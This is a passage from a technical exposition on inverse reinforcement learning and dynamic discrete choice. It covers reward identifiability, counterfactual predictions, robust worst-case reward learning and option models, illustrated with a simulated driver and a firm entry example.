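In this framework the reward can also depend on the next state. Apart from rewards in situations that never arise, demonstrations by a softmax expert then can't rule out two kinds of change to the reward, potential shaping and any change that keeps the average reward over the possible next states the same. Neither affects which actions are best in that environment, so an analyst can still compute an optimal policy there. But demonstrations by an expert who always takes a best action don't show how often a softmax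 expert with the same reward would take the second-best one.

The second kind of change can matter in a new environment. Suppose a turn is equally likely to lead to a clear street or a jammed one, and its average reward is 1. The reward could be 1 in both cases, or 11 on a clear street and −9 in a jam, or the other way round. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 90%, the average becomes 1, −7 or 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, any average reward is consistent with the data. This result requires a reward that can depend on the next state. With rewards of the form r(s,a), only potential shaping remains, which is less damaging but still changes the predictions for the loop.

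The test can also help the analyst decide what data to collect next. Skalse and colleagues consider people who choose between two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one more often when the difference in reward is larger. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition. For example, an analyst could ask the driver to compare one turn off the main road with one decision to stay on it, ignoring everything that follows. If the answers also follow the softmax rule, they would match the choices predicted for the loop, which differ between rewards A, B and C. If the driver always chose the better option, the answers would reveal less, because they would show which option is better but not by how much.

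### Predictions that don't need the reward

Some changes to the environment have predictable effects even though the reward isn't unique. Suppose the city bans the turn from the side street back to the main road. Rewards A, B and C all predict that a driver on the main road will then choose the side street 40% of the time instead of 50%. Potential shaping still cancels out when an action disappears, but not when an action leads somewhere new, as in the loop.

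Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which changes have predictable effects in this sense. The effect is predictable when a known amount is added to an action's reward, or when an action is removed and the remaining actions lead to the same places as before. The effect of changing a reward by a percentage usually isn't predictable, because it depends on the size of the original reward.

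They illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, being active has a fixed cost of 5.5, and leaving earns a scrap value of 10. The firm's behaviour doesn't determine all three numbers, so analysts often set one of them to zero. They infer an entry cost of −0.5 if they set the scrap value to zero, but 113.5 if they set the fixed cost to zero. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour exactly. The table shows how likely an inactive firm is to enter when demand is low.

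| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two subsidies are equal at the true entry cost of 9, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But with an entry cost of −0.5, the percentage subsidy becomes a small tax, and at 113.5 it is more than ten times too large.

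The same thing happened with real data on US farmland. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated farmers' costs in two ways, first by setting some of them to zero and then by using land prices. Both versions gave the same long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns, 0.57. But for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the first version predicted 32% more cropland and the second predicted 16% less.

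Predicting how the expert's behaviour will change may not show how much better or worse off the expert will be. If every reward doubles, all the compatible reward functions imply the same new behaviour but different gains for the expert.

If the expert has hidden types, Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply their conditions to each type separately, once the analyst has recovered the types' policies. This separation is necessary because the same overall choice frequencies can lead to different predictions. Suppose a driver passes a junction once per trip, and goes left 25% of the time, straight on 25% and right 50%. If the driver has a single mode and the city closes the road straight ahead, the softmax rule predicts a left turn 33% of the time. But the driver might instead have two equally common modes, redrawn on each trip. One goes left, straight on and right with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and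 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. These modes produce the same overall frequencies, but applying the softmax rule to each one predicts a left turn 44% of the time after the closure, because most of the trips that would have gone straight on are in the mode that also often goes left.

### Comparing policies without a normalisation

An analyst can also learn how much better one policy is than another by the expert's standards without fixing the reward of any action, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026). Potential shaping changes the total discounted reward of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between two policies' totals stays the same. The analyst can therefore use log π(a|s) as if it were the true reward.

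For a driver who starts on the main road, always choosing the side street is worth 4.23 more than always choosing the main road, whether the true reward is A, B or C. After the city builds the loop, the difference is 0 under A, −8.25 under B and 4.23 under C. The first comparison is valid only for the original transitions and the expert's own discount factor.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the policy and the transitions, often with flexible machine learning methods whose errors can bias the result. van der Laan and colleagues calculate the difference from these estimates, then add a correction based on how sensitive the answer is to small errors in them. Under their conditions, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n independent demonstrations, and the analyst can calculate a valid confidence interval. The interval covers only sampling error, not the possibility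 that the expert departs from the softmax rule. The theory also assumes a single policy that depends on the recorded state, so it doesn't directly cover an expert with hidden modes.

### Choosing for the worst case

When the explanations that fit the demonstrations give different answers, the analyst can at least report the range of those answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that when the answer is a single number, its possible values form an interval, and they show how to calculate the endpoints.

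Sometimes the analyst has to choose one answer anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward and act as if it were true. They propose choosing for the worst case instead. Let R be the set of rewards that fit all the data, and let L(r,x) be the loss from choosing x if the true reward is r. The robust choice is the x that minimises

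max L(r,x) over all r in R.

If the true reward is in R, the actual loss can't exceed this minimum. Lazzati and Metelli call the minimum the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task, and the analyst can use it to decide whether to collect more data before acting.

The test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no, so it fails even if two compatible rewards differ trivially. Suppose one reward gives action 1 a value of 1 and action 2 a value of 0, while the other gives them 0.9 and 1. The best actions differ, but always choosing action 1 never loses more than 0.1. Choosing it 91% of the time lowers the worst expected loss slightly, to 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend an even mixture for this kind of example, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

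The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more an expert values one policy than another. It accepts demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories or policies, and finds the smallest and largest differences, m and M, that fit this feedback. The robust estimate is the midpoint (M + m)/2, with an error of at most (M − m)/2. If some reward satisfies all the constraints by a margin, the data and computing time needed for a given accuracy grow polynomially with the size of the problem.

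In a small simulation, a person named Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and Rob-ReL has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed it down to between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true value, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64. The actual error was 0.19, so the guarantee was very conservative. It also could not show which policy Alice prefers, because the interval includes zero.

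The worst case may also be very unlikely. Lazzati and Metelli use it because they don't assume any probabilities for the compatible rewards. An analyst who can justify such probabilities could minimise the average loss instead.

The same criterion also applies to beliefs and errors. On the unusual days in the earlier example, the long road is worth 1.39 more than the short one if the driver likes the view, but 2.20 less if the driver misjudges distances. A navigation system that always suggests the long road risks a loss of 2.20, and one that always suggests the short road risks 1.39. Suggesting the long road 39% of the time limits the expected loss to about 0.85 under either explanation. But this guarantee holds only if one of the two explanations is true. If the analyst allows every way of turning rewards into behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out any useful guarantee.

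### Disabling an option

Option models C and D, which produce identical demonstrations, show how a model can be good enough for prediction but not for intervention. In both, the driver switches between commuting and searching with probability 0.2 on each block. But commuting ends and the driver chooses again with probability 0.4 on each block in model C, and on every block in model D.

Suppose the driver hears that the office is closed. The driver can no longer choose to commute, but a driver who is already commuting continues until that option ends. The ending probabilities stay the same. Commuters slow on a block with probability 0.1 and searchers with probability 0.7, so the models make these predictions for a driver who is commuting now:

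| Probability of slowing on the next block | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Both options available | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 |
| Commuting disabled | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34 | 0.70 |

The result about removing actions doesn't help here because it requires the analyst to know how often the expert makes each choice, and the choices between options are hidden. How the option is disabled also matters. If the news interrupted commuting immediately, both models would predict 0.70.

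Models C and D are only two of the possibilities. Commuting could end with any probability β between 0.25 and 1. The driver would then slow on the next block with probability 0.1 + 0.6β, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.70. The robust prediction is 0.475, with an error of at most 0.225.

Recordings that start when the driver sets off would let the analyst tell the models apart, if the first choice of option follows the same probabilities as later ones. The driver would choose commuting 50% of the time in model C and 80% in model D, and so would slow on the first block 40% of the time in C and 22% in D. With about 30 such recordings, this gap would be twice the standard error. With many more, the analyst could estimate both the probability of choosing commuting and β precisely. If the driver slows on the first block with probability p, the probability of choosing commuting is (0.7 − p)/0.6, and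 β is 0.2 divided by the probability of choosing searching.
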